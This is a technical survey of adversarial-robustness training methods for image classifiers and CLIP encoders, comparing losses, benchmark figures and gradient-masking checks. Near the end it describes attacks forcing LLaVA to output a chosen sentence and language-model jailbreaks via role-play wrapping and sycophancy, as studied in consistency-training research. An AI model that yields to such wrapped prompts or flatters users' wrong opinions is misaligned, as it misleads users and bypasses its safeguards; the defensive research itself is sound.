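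*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Through Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2024) adds to the cross-entropy a loss that uses the whole batch at once. For an image i and another image p of the same class, with embeddings $z_i$ and $z_p$ of length 1, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(z_i,z_p)/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(\cos(z_i,z_a)/\tau)},$$

averaged over all such pairs. The sum covers every other image in the batch, and the temperature τ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar ones. Collapse is expensive here. If all embeddings are equal, every image in a batch of 128 has a loss of log 127, or 4.8. But the positive pairs are different photographs of the same class, not an image and its perturbed copy, so the loss says nothing about small perturbations unless the batch contains them.

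In *Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) combined two aims, "alignment", meaning that g(x) and g(x') are close, and "exclusion", meaning that the features of different classes are far apart. They found that networks trained with three standard methods, including TRADES, fell short on both. The features of some clean images were more than 2.0 from those of their adversarial copies, and the features of some images from different classes were within 5.0 of each other.

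The exclusion step attacks an image of another class until the network mistakes it for the class of x. If the network then predicts the same class for x and the attacked image, an extra loss lowers its confidence in that class. The placement of the stop-gradient determines whether this loss acts mostly on the attacked image or mostly on x. The alignment step multiplies each feature by the weight that the head gives it for the true class. At test time the true class is unknown, so this step uses the network's initial prediction instead. The head then classifies the reweighted features.

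With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training plus the two additions is reported to have 85.10% clean accuracy and 89.03% accuracy under PGD. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so the PGD attack must have been failing. Under AutoAttack, the same network has 59.15% accuracy.

The reweighting probably explains the higher accuracy under PGD. Features in a ResNet are never negative when they reach the head, so after reweighting, the score of the class predicted at first is a sum of squared weights times non-negative numbers. That class usually wins again by a larger margin. The network mostly makes the same predictions with greater confidence, which shrinks the gradients that PGD relies on. An experiment by Zhou and colleagues supports this reading. They added the reweighting to networks already trained with other methods, without any further training, and accuracy under PGD rose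 by 18 to 31 points while clean accuracy hardly changed. The feature extractor was the same as before, so it can't have become more robust.

Zhou and colleagues also designed attacks that take the first prediction into account. These lowered robust accuracy from 89.03% to 54.43%. Under the adaptive version of AutoAttack, TRADES with their additions was only 0.74 and 1.20 points ahead of plain TRADES on two wide networks. A gain of about a point may well be real, and the loss that separates the classes could account for some of it, but it is far smaller than the doubling of robust accuracy that the standard attacks seemed to show.

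### Features that move with the input

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, question whether features should stay put in the first place. A robust classifier has to keep its prediction under a perturbation Δ, they argue, but its internal picture of the image should change, in proportion to how much the image has changed. For every layer, with output h, they ask that

$$h(x+\mu\Delta)-h(x)=\mu\,\big(h(x+\Delta)-h(x)\big)\qquad\text{for } 0\le\mu\le1 .$$

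Half the perturbation should move the features half as far. A feature-distance loss has a different ideal, in which the right-hand side is zero.

The condition can't define robustness by itself, because every linear function satisfies it exactly, including the linear classifier of 3s and 7s that FGSM fooled 99% of the time. *Robust Alignment* presents it as a guiding idea for use alongside a loss that keeps the label fixed. It also has a practical advantage, because gradient attacks during training work better when the layers behave linearly between x and x'.

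The evidence for it comes from images close to the decision boundary. Wang, Ye and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and picked out the images whose predicted class an attack could change with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Cutting the perturbations on those images to a tenth of the budget, or removing them, barely affected the network's final robustness, and small perturbations gave better clean accuracy than full ones. Doing the same to the remaining images did serious damage. Training the network to withstand the whole budget on images near the boundary therefore seems to reduce clean accuracy and add little robustness. This finding is useful, but it concerns the size of the perturbation and would make sense without any theory about features.

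Their training loss also doesn't act on the features directly. They crop or flip an image in two different ways, attack both versions, and blend the two attacked images. The loss trains the network to match its prediction for the blend to the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and with smaller perturbations for fragile images, this gave 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for adversarial training. The closest competitor, which requires the predictions on the two attacked versions to agree, had 83.42% and 47.72%, but its differences from the new method are about as large as the variation between runs. When added to a stronger method with averaged weights, and with a slightly different ResNet-18, the new loss reached 82.76% clean accuracy and 51.65% under AutoAttack, about half a point and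 a full point above the best earlier result of that kind.

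## The three methods tested against each other

Wang and colleagues tested stability, adversarial and Siamese training in the same experiments. On CIFAR-10, Siamese training beat stability training by almost 46 points under the largest perturbation. That margin probably overstates Siamese training's advantage, because they used only the FGSM attack, and a related family of defences lost nearly all of its apparent robustness when other researchers attacked it properly.

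### The 2016 experiments

The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 10,000 test images. The base network for CIFAR-10 was a VGG model with 16 layers of weights. Wang and colleagues attacked each trained network with FGSM at every whole-number size from 0 to 10 on the 0–255 scale. These are some of the CIFAR-10 accuracies:

| Training | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 5 | Size 8 | Size 10 |
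|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.95% | 78.07% | 61.38% | 37.67% | 26.23% | 20.92% |
| Stability | 93.81% | 78.01% | 60.34% | 36.33% | 25.11% | 20.25% |
| Siamese | 93.96% | 93.88% | 90.13% | 81.21% | 73.21% | 65.98% |

On CIFAR-10, the stability-trained network was slightly worse than the original at every size, although Wang and colleagues write that all the methods improve the base networks under attack.

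The CIFAR-10 results leave out adversarial training, the main rival. Wang and colleagues explain that earlier forms of it didn't work on networks with batch normalisation, and they mention that Kurakin and colleagues had just published ways around the problem. On MNIST they did include it, so the network there presumably had no batch normalisation:

| Training | Size 0 | Size 5 | Size 8 | Size 10 |
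|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.98% | 97.09% | 94.22% | 91.53% |
| Adversarial | 98.96% | 97.80% | 96.47% | 95.57% |
| Stability | 99.06% | 97.47% | 95.37% | 93.30% |
| Siamese | 99.03% | 97.26% | 95.01% | 92.76% |

On MNIST, adversarial training did best, removing nearly half of the original network's errors at size 10. It had the advantage of training on adversarial examples, while the other two methods trained on random copies. Siamese training did slightly worse than stability training at every size from 1 to 10, although its loss had produced a 46-point gain on CIFAR-10.

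The MNIST attack was very mild. A size of 10 is about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, where researchers usually allow 0.3. Even the undefended network classified more than 91% of the digits correctly. At size 10, the results for stability and Siamese training differ by 54 images out of 10,000. Wang and colleagues report one figure per method and no spread over repeated runs, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

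### ARC and ARCA

Wang and colleagues also summarise each network in a single number, the Adversarial Robustness of Classifiers (ARC). For each image, let D be the size of the smallest change that alters the network's prediction but not the oracle's label. ARC is the average of D over all images, with D capped at a threshold δ, above which they assume that the oracle's label changes too. For whole-number sizes,

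$$\mathrm{ARC}=\sum_{i=1}^{\delta-1} i\,P(D=i)+\delta\,P(D\ge\delta).$$

A second measure, ARCA, also takes accuracy into account:

$$\mathrm{ARCA}=\text{clean accuracy}\times\frac{\mathrm{ARC}}{\delta}.$$

| Training | CIFAR-10 ARC | CIFAR-10 ARCA | MNIST ARC | MNIST ARCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.98 | 0.425 | 10.59 | 0.953 |
| Adversarial | – | – | 10.73 | 0.965 |
| Stability | 4.87 | 0.416 | 10.67 | 0.960 |
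| Siamese | 8.93 | 0.763 | 10.64 | 0.958 |

The text gives the threshold as 10, but the printed values imply 11. An image that the network classifies correctly at sizes 0 to 3 but not at size 4 has D = 4 and counts as correct in four of the eleven accuracies. The sum of the accuracies at sizes 0 to 10 is therefore the average of D, with D capped at 11. For the original CIFAR-10 network this sum is 4.9798, exactly the printed ARC, and 0.9395 × 4.9798 / 11 gives the printed ARCA of 0.4253. The error doesn't change any ranking.

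The way ARC is calculated differs from its definition. By the definition, a classifier that always answers "cat" has the highest possible ARC, because no perturbation changes its prediction. By the calculation, it would score only 1.1 out of 11 on ten equally common classes, because it is correct on a tenth of the images at each perturbation size. The calculation is more sensible, but it already includes clean accuracy, so ARCA counts clean accuracy twice.

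A more serious problem is that ARC requires the smallest harmful change, but FGSM tries only one direction per image. If a harmful change of size 2 exists in another direction, FGSM may miss it, and the image may count as robust up to size 10. The reported ARC values are therefore probably too high, and by different amounts for different networks.

### Why did two similar methods differ by 46 points?

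Stability and Siamese training both use randomly perturbed copies, so the gap between them on CIFAR-10 must come from the loss or from how Wang and colleagues applied it.

The feature loss may simply be better. Random signs of size 10 lowered the original VGG network's accuracy by less than 0.2 points, so its predictions on noisy copies were probably close to those on clean images, which would make a loss on predictions small. A loss on features can still be large in that case, and it is most sensitive to the directions in which the features move furthest. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) provides some evidence that the choice of loss matters for noisy pairs. It describes a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images and copies with Gaussian noise. With a loss that relates each image to its copy, robustness to twenty-step PGD rose significantly as the noise got stronger, but with a competing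 loss that makes no such comparison, it did not noticeably improve.

But the Siamese result is suspiciously good. Jin and Rinard's random pairs gave 36.90% accuracy under AutoAttack and lowered clean accuracy by about 25 points. The Siamese network lost no clean accuracy, and its 73.21% at size 8 is close to the 75.28% that the best CIFAR-10 model on the 2026 leaderboard achieved under AutoAttack. It's hard to believe that fine-tuning a VGG network on noisy copies achieved nearly the same robustness ten years earlier.

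Gradient masking would explain the high accuracy without any real robustness. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image. Training on noisy pairs could make the loss flat or uneven close to each image without moving the decision boundary, and the gradient would then point in a useless direction. At perturbation size 1, the Siamese network lost 0.08 points of accuracy and the original network lost 16, which is consistent with both gradient masking and real robustness.

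The scale of the features is a third possibility, though it can't explain the result by itself. Shrinking the features and enlarging the head's weights to match leaves the class scores unchanged, so FGSM finds the same perturbations. Scale can matter indirectly if the head's weights grow faster than the features shrink, because the network then becomes so confident that the gradient rounds to zero. Scale also determines how strongly the pair loss acts. The same weight α could produce a strong penalty for a distance summed over hundreds of features and a negligible one for a KL divergence close to zero. Wang and colleagues don't report the loss weights or the amount of noise, so they may have compared a strong penalty with a weak one.

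All three explanations predict high accuracy under FGSM, so the published data cannot separate them, but further tests could. PGD with many random starts would reveal an uneven loss surface, dividing the class scores by a constant would reveal excessive confidence, and training with several values of α would show whether stability training was just too weak. Nobody appears to have published a re-test of the Siamese network with PGD or AutoAttack.

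Zhang and colleagues made the comparison missing from the 2016 table, testing stability training and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under the same twenty-step PGD attack. Stability training kept the 0.15% accuracy mentioned earlier, while their own version of Kurakin and colleagues' adversarial training kept 45.89% and the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47.04%. Adversarial training therefore beat stability training by about 46 points, although the version of Kurakin and colleagues' method also had 9.4 points lower clean accuracy.

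Stability training does much better when the classifier also adds noise at test time. Li and colleagues compared this combination with TRADES under PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small L2 perturbation that causes an error. Their method was slightly less accurate than TRADES against small perturbations and more accurate against large ones. They note that the empirical accuracy was noticeably higher than their certified bound, so either the bound is loose or a stronger attack would lower the accuracy.

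### The same losses on FGSM copies

To separate the choice of loss from the choice of perturbed copy, Laermann and colleagues used FGSM to make the copy x' during training for stability training, data augmentation and adversarial training. Adversarial training gave equal weight to the label losses for x and x'. They used the same ResNet-18 and 200 ImageNet classes as in their noise experiments, with seven training perturbation sizes between 0.001 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

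The stability-trained network did better than the starting network at every perturbation size tested. Adversarial training gave little or no improvement against very small perturbations but overtook stability training at medium sizes. Choosing the best adversarially trained network for a perturbation size of 0.1 instead of 0.001 improved accuracy on medium and large perturbations and reduced it on some small ones. The same change made almost no difference to stability training.

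Laermann and colleagues used a perturbation size of 0.001 to represent practical conditions. That is about a quarter of one brightness level, too small for an ordinary image file to store. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is 31 times as large and much closer to the sizes at which adversarial training did best. The results from the middle of the tested range therefore matter more to a developer worried about deliberate attacks.

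Data augmentation did no better than the starting network, which is puzzling because it has the same expected loss as the adversarial training used by Laermann and colleagues. If we replace half the images with adversarial copies, the expected loss is half the label loss on x plus half the label loss on x'. In practice, adversarial training processed both versions of every image at each step, while augmentation processed only one. Laermann and colleagues also stopped training according to accuracy on undistorted images, which may have favoured less robust networks. Whatever the cause, two methods with the same expected loss gave very different results, so a difference between methods in such an experiment need not come from the loss.

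Stability training with Gaussian noise also improved accuracy under FGSM, unlike in Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. Laermann and colleagues acknowledge that robustness to FGSM is a poor indicator of robustness to attacks in general, and present the finding only as a possible research direction.

### Logit pairing

Logits are the class scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a comparison of these scores to adversarial training:

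$$J+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D\big(z(x_i),z(x'_i)\big).$$

J is the label loss on the clean and adversarial images, z(x) is the vector of class scores, and D is an L2 loss. The argument for the extra term is that adversarial training teaches the network to label a perturbed cat as a cat, but not that the picture resembles a particular cat in the training set.

As a control, Kannan and colleagues tried clean logit pairing, which pairs two randomly chosen clean images, usually of different classes, with Gaussian noise added to the inputs. This does not directly train the network to resist perturbations, yet accuracy under PGD was high. They suspected that the loss worked by keeping the logits small, so they also tried penalising only the size of the logits (logit squeezing). On MNIST, squeezing gave 86.4% accuracy under forty-step PGD, against 93.2% for adversarial training, with a small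 fraction of the computation. The test may be at fault when a control does almost as well as the treatment, but they concluded that clean logit pairing deserved study as a defence.

The main claim in "Adversarial Logit Pairing" concerned ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and attacks of up to ten steps that aimed at a chosen wrong class. Accuracy under these attacks was 0.7% with ordinary training, 3.9% with adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked images, and 27.9% with adversarial logit pairing. The paper described the 27.9% result as the state of the art.

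Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released ImageNet network. Raising the number of PGD steps in the original evaluation code from 20 to 100 reduced the network's accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of the images. When any wrong class counted as a success, accuracy fell to 0.1%. Plots showed that the loss near individual test images was sometimes lower and bumpier than in an ordinary network, and the attack needed more steps to succeed.

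Kannan and colleagues told the researchers who ran the re-test that the published figures came from different, unreleased models. The re-test therefore shows that the released network is not robust, but it didn't cover the network behind the 27.9%, which other researchers couldn't check.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own networks with clean logit pairing and squeezing and tested all the variants. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the accuracies were:

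| Training | Clean | PGD, 40 small steps, 1 start | PGD, 200 large steps, 1 start | PGD, 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Half adversarial images | 99.1% | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% |
| Half adversarial images, with adversarial logit pairing | 98.3% | 97.2% | 95.3% | 89.9% |
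| Adversarial images only | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Each large step was two thirds of the perturbation budget, so it could jump over small bumps in the loss. Using many starting points helped because, for some digits, PGD found an adversarial example from only a few of them. Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at random nearby points. From a single start, it left accuracy at 44.8% for clean logit pairing and 54.1% for logit squeezing. An attack that doesn't use the network's own gradients can get stuck on the same bumps.

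On CIFAR-10, the stronger attack reversed the ranking of the squeezed network and an adversarially trained one. Ten-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 16/255 left the squeezed network with 27.0% accuracy and the adversarially trained one with 16.0%. With 400 steps and 100 starts, their accuracies fell to 1.7% and 6.7%.

Adversarial logit pairing kept a small advantage in some settings. On MNIST, it raised accuracy by 1.7 points when half the training images were adversarial, but lowered it from 88.0% to 85.7% when all of them were. On CIFAR-10, the best network with pairing was 3.4 points more accurate than the best without it. Mosbach and colleagues tested only 1,000 images per dataset, so each accuracy has a standard error of about one point. They also say they can't tell whether the gains are real or come from further distortion of the loss surface.

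This history is a reason for caution about the Siamese result. Clean logit pairing and Siamese training both penalize differences between outputs or features, train with noise but no attack, and keep clean accuracy high. The 66% for Siamese training was measured under an even weaker attack than the 62.4% that fell to 4.1%. The analogy is limited because Siamese training compares an image with its own copy, which has a much better theoretical case than pairing random images.

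### How researchers test for gradient masking

An attack can show that a network is fragile, but a failed attack doesn't show that it is robust. The results that Zhang and colleagues report for two TRADES networks on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031, show how much depends on the attack:

| Attack | TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | TRADES, 1/λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | 84.41% | 81.58% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 84.03% | 81.24% |
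| DeepFool | 59.10% | 61.38% |
| FGSM with momentum, several steps | 51.26% | 57.95% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.14% | 56.61% |

The weakest attacks in the table mostly reflect clean accuracy, so they favour the less robust network.

For a network without much gradient masking, stronger attacks lower accuracy gradually. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) reports that an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network had an accuracy of 31.50% under FGSM, 28.38% under twenty-step PGD, 28.28% under 100 steps and 24.30% under AutoAttack. A drop from 66% to almost zero would be a very different pattern, so testers increase the number of steps and starts until accuracy stops falling. Mosbach and colleagues also recommend searching over step sizes.

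Transferred attacks provide another check, in which testers make adversarial images on one network and test them on another, without using the second network's gradients. If the second network misclassifies these images more often than images from a direct attack, the direct attack is failing. Li and colleagues ran this check with images made on a network from Mądry and colleagues. Li's defence also adds random noise, which makes single gradients unreliable, so the team averaged the gradient over many noisy copies, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends.

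A cheaper check needs no attack. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use a geometric theorem about Gaussian noise. If a network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within an L2 distance of

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

of an error, with $\Phi^{-1}$ as in the formula for randomised smoothing. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.23, although the noise itself moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.5. A network that resists small attacks around noisy images must therefore make few errors in noise. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that were known to rely on gradient masking, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

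Failing the check suggests that a network is vulnerable to attacks but does not prove it, because the theorem concerns attacks on noisy images rather than clean ones. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, resists small perturbations without doing better in noise. Passing is even weaker evidence of robustness for methods that train on noise, such as Siamese training, because that training would probably let a network pass whether or not it resists attacks.

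AutoAttack is now a common minimum standard, but its attacks are fixed in advance and can miss weaknesses in a particular defence. Testers therefore add attacks designed for that defence, as Zhou and colleagues did for their reweighted features.

Random variation limits how finely we can rank methods, even when the attack is strong. *Improving Neural Network Robustness via Persistency of Excitation* (2021) reports a variation of 0.01% or less when AutoAttack is repeated on the same network. Retraining produces more variation. In *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020), six training runs of one method gave between 51.70% and 52.35% accuracy under 100-step PGD, with a standard deviation of 0.22 points. For TRADES on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues report spreads from 0.07 to 1.17 points, depending on the weight of the pair loss. A half-point lead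 in single runs is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

### What a fair comparison of the six methods would need

Some of the six combinations of perturbation and loss have been compared fairly reliably. With the same small network, adversarial training has 42.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, TRADES has 48.54% and the feature-based AR-AT has 49.02%. But nobody appears to have tested all six combinations under the same conditions.

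Such an experiment would start every method from the same network, use the same clean label loss, training images and batch normalisation, and change only the copy and the pair loss. The adversarial methods would share a norm and budget. Each random method would need several noise levels, because the best noise for training isn't necessarily as large as the attack. It would also help to vary the adversarial methods' attack objective separately from their training loss. Otherwise, if a method that uses the KL divergence for both beats one that attacks the label loss and penalises feature distance, we can't tell which difference was responsible.

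The weight α needs equally careful tuning for every method. A feature distance and a KL divergence have different scales, so setting α = 1 for both would be unfair. Researchers should try the same number of settings for each method and choose among them on held-out images under a strong attack. Plotting clean against robust accuracy for all the weights would be more informative than reporting one network per method. In the earlier TRADES results, changing only the weight nearly doubled robust accuracy, so a comparison at one arbitrary weight could have made the method look weak or strong.

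The feature losses also need a guard against shrinking, and the results should include the feature margin alongside the feature distance.

If the experimenters use FGSM to save time, they have to watch for catastrophic overfitting. A simple check, shown in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, is to compare the loss on FGSM copies with the loss on seven-step PGD copies throughout training. The two losses stay close as long as the one-step attack works.

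The final tests should include AutoAttack, an attack designed for each method, and ordinary distortions such as noise, blur and JPEG compression. Stability training was meant to handle ordinary distortions, so a ranking based only on attacks would not test its main purpose. The experimenters could check whether a method improved g or only the whole classifier by freezing g and training a new head on clean images, as Xing and colleagues did for adversarial training.

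The basic grid needs 150 training runs, with five weights per method and five runs per weight. A multi-step adversarial run on a ResNet-18 takes about two hours in Pan's benchmark, and the random methods need far fewer passes through the network. Training would therefore take at most roughly 300 hours on one GPU, not counting extra noise levels or attack objectives.

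## Paired training without labels: image encoders and language models

The networks compared so far learned from labelled pictures with a fixed list of classes. Many large models have no such list. An image encoder for a search engine or a chatbot outputs a feature vector, and a language model outputs text that usually has no single correct version. Without a correct answer to compare the output with, a label loss on x' cannot be computed. Prediction and feature losses still work because they need only x and x'. Virtual adversarial training could learn from unlabelled pictures for the same reason.

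Training without labels needs another way to prevent collapse, where the encoder maps every input to the same vector. One option is to use other inputs as negatives and train the encoder to keep their features away from those of x. Another is to freeze a copy of the original model and use its output on x as the target. If the loss is the squared distance to this target, a collapsed encoder does best by mapping every image to the average of the original feature vectors. Its loss is then their average squared distance from that point, which is large if the original encoder was useful. Shrinking the features also raises the loss, because halving a vector that matches its target moves it half its length away. However, matching the frozen model also preserves its flaws.

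### Adversarial copies in contrastive learning

Contrastive methods such as SimCLR alter each image in two ways, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and train the encoder to match the versions that belong together. In a batch of B images, let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the feature vectors, or embeddings, of the two versions of image i. The loss for that image is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{B}\exp(u_k\cdot v_i/\tau)},$$

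where τ is again the temperature. This is the cross-entropy of a classifier with B classes, one per image, in which $u_k/\tau$ plays the part of the head's weights for class k.

In *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples*, Ho and Vasconcelos (2020) used this reading to design an attack that needs no labels. They start with one altered version of each image, then take a single FGSM step on the whole batch to change the images that supply the weights and raise the total loss. Each perturbed image then forms a positive pair with its unperturbed version and serves as a negative for the rest of the batch.

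The negatives also give the attack a direction for its first step, which feature distance alone does not provide at x' = x. If the embeddings have length 1, an image's similarity to itself is at its maximum at that point and contributes no gradient, so the first step depends only on the other images. It pushes each embedding towards the embeddings of the images that the encoder most easily confuses with it.

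Ho and Vasconcelos wanted better features rather than robustness. They added the adversarial loss to SimCLR, with separate batch normalisation for the perturbed images, and trained a simple classifier on the resulting features. Clean accuracy rose from 53.79% to 55.52% on CIFAR-100 and from 40.11% to 41.62% on Tiny-ImageNet, but hardly changed on CIFAR-10 (83.27% against 83.32%). On CIFAR-100, PGD, a stronger attack than FGSM, gave slightly lower accuracy.

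*THAT* used contrastive pairs for robustness a year later, but also used labels. A frozen encoder, pretrained without labels, computes the features of the clean image. The network is trained to produce features for the adversarial copy that are close to these and far from the stored features of other images. A separate output classifies the adversarial copy and is trained with a label loss. Compared with adversarial training, this raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 57.61% to 60.38% and accuracy under 1,000-step PGD from 42.14% to 44.22%, with a 152-layer network and a perturbation budget of 16/255. As in Xie and Yuille's tests, the attack targeted a random wrong class.

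### Robust CLIP

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on 400 million image–text pairs so that a picture and its description get similar embeddings. For zero-shot classification, we embed a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for every class and choose the class whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. The text embeddings act as the classification head, so anyone can make a new classifier by writing class names. Vision-language models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use CLIP's image encoder and pass its output to a language model that describes the picture or answers questions about it.

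TeCoA, an earlier method, adversarially trained the encoder on ImageNet labels, with the text embeddings of the ImageNet classes as the head. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out that fine-tuning for those classes can distort the embeddings of everything else. TeCoA's loss also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the embedding, so training can change the length arbitrarily, even though LLaVA and similar models use that length.

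Their own method, FARE, replaces the labels with a frozen copy of the original encoder. If φ is the encoder being tuned and $\varphi_{\text{orig}}$ the original, the loss is

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\varphi(x')-\varphi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

Ten-step PGD searches for the perturbed copy x' whose embedding is furthest from the original CLIP encoder's embedding of x, and training then reduces that distance. Since x' = x is one of the allowed copies, a small loss also means that clean images keep almost the same embeddings. LLaVA can therefore use the new encoder without being retrained. Fine-tuning takes two epochs on ImageNet without the labels and uses about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP.

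Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that nearby embeddings have similar cosines with every text t:

$$\big|\cos(\varphi(x),t)-\cos(\varphi_{\text{orig}}(x),t)\big|\;\le\;\frac{2}{\|\varphi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2}\,\big\|\varphi(x)-\varphi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2 .$$

The inequality is stated for clean images, but it holds for any two vectors, so we can put the attacked embedding φ(x') in place of φ(x). Suppose the original embedding has length 10 and the attacked one lies 0.1 away from it. Each cosine then changes by at most 0.02, so the top class stays the same if its cosine was more than 0.04 above the next highest. This condition is another form of the feature margin, and it works for any list of class names.

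They tested the encoders with two of the attacks in AutoAttack. The number after each method is its training budget in units of 1/255, and the middle columns are averages over 13 datasets other than ImageNet:

| Encoder | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, 2/255 | Other datasets, 4/255 | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 74.9% | 0.0% |
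| TeCoA, 2 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% | 80.2% | 37.3% |
| FARE, 2 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 74.2% | 16.6% |
| TeCoA, 4 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 75.2% | 44.3% |
| FARE, 4 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 70.4% | 33.3% |

FARE's main advantage is its clean accuracy, which is about seven points higher than TeCoA's on datasets other than ImageNet. It is not clearly more robust on those datasets. With a training budget of 4/255, the two methods are nearly equally robust to attacks of 4/255, and with the smaller training budget TeCoA is ahead by 6.5 points. On ImageNet, where the labels match the task, TeCoA is far more robust. A label loss seems better for a known task, and a frozen target for an encoder that people will use for many tasks.

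Training against the frozen target preserves embeddings only on images like those in the fine-tuning data. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, clean accuracy dropped from 62.6% to 18.3% with FARE at the larger perturbation budget, and to 22.5% with TeCoA.

FARE had a clearer lead over TeCoA inside LLaVA. Schlarmann and colleagues tested captioning on COCO using CIDEr, which scores how well a caption matches captions written by people. The original encoder scored 115.5 on clean images and 3.1 under attack at 4/255. With the larger training budget, also 4/255, FARE scored 102.4 and 40.9, while TeCoA scored 88.3 and 35.3. They also tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. With 10,000 attack steps per image, they succeeded in all 150 attempts against the original encoder and in none against either encoder trained at 4/255. Attacks with 500 steps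 were much less successful, so a fair test required the longer attack.

### Sim-CLIP and the missing predictor

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, replaced the frozen target with a Siamese loss. Let $r$ and $r'$ be the current encoder's embeddings of x and x', and let sg mark a stop-gradient. They minimise

$$-\tfrac12\cos\big(r',\mathrm{sg}(r)\big)-\tfrac12\cos\big(r,\mathrm{sg}(r')\big).$$

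They argue that squared distance puts too much weight on pixel-level detail, but FARE measures the distance between embeddings, not pixels. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos, so the two losses differ only by constants. Unlike squared distance, the cosine loss doesn't constrain the embedding's length.

The stop-gradient in this formula does not prevent collapse as intended. One term sends a gradient through $r'$ and the other through $r$, so together they give exactly half the gradient of −cos(r, r') without any stop-gradient. SimSiam has a small predictor network that makes the two sides different, but the formula for Sim-CLIP has no predictor. If the code follows the formula, the encoder probably avoids collapse because it starts from CLIP and trains for only two epochs at a low learning rate. It's unclear what the training attack maximises, because the attack as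 printed uses true labels, which the method discards.

Hossain and Imteaj report that Sim-CLIP does better than FARE on most tests. With LLaVA on COCO and a training budget of 4/255, Sim-CLIP scored 122.3 on clean images and 90.3 under attack at 4/255, against 119.4 and 83.5 for FARE. Sim-CLIP's clean score is slightly above the original encoder's 121.9, which is surprising because its loss doesn't tie the embeddings to those the language model was trained on.

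The attack was probably weak. In tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, FARE scored only 40.9 under attack at the same budget, 43 points lower than here. Its clean score was also 17 points lower there, so the set-ups differ in other ways, but the gap under attack is much larger. Sim-CLIP's seven-point lead might not hold under the stronger attack.

A later paper, *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), describes FARE as a way to remedy TeCoA's overfitting without using the text encoder, and proposes guiding the adversarial fine-tuning with text instead.

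### Plain prompts and wrapped prompts

Language models have a similar weakness. A model may answer a question correctly but change its answer when the user mentions a wrong opinion (sycophancy). It may also refuse a dangerous request but comply when the same request comes inside a role-play (one kind of jailbreak). *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats both as failures of consistency. Here x is the plain prompt, and x' is the same prompt with the misleading text around it.

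They compared two losses. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues had introduced for sycophancy, works on the output. The original model writes a reply y to the plain prompt, and training raises the probability of that reply after the wrapped prompt. The loss is

$$-\log p(y\mid x').$$

The BCT loss, averaged over the original model's possible replies, is the cross-entropy between that model's predictions on x and the tuned model's predictions on x'. BCT therefore uses the same prediction loss as stability training, except that the target is frozen and the loss is estimated from sampled text.

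Activation consistency training (ACT), their own method, compares internal states. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a vector for every token. Let $h_{t,l}$ be this vector for token t at layer l. The loss is the average of

$$\big\|h_{t,l}(x')-h^{\text{orig}}_{t,l}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

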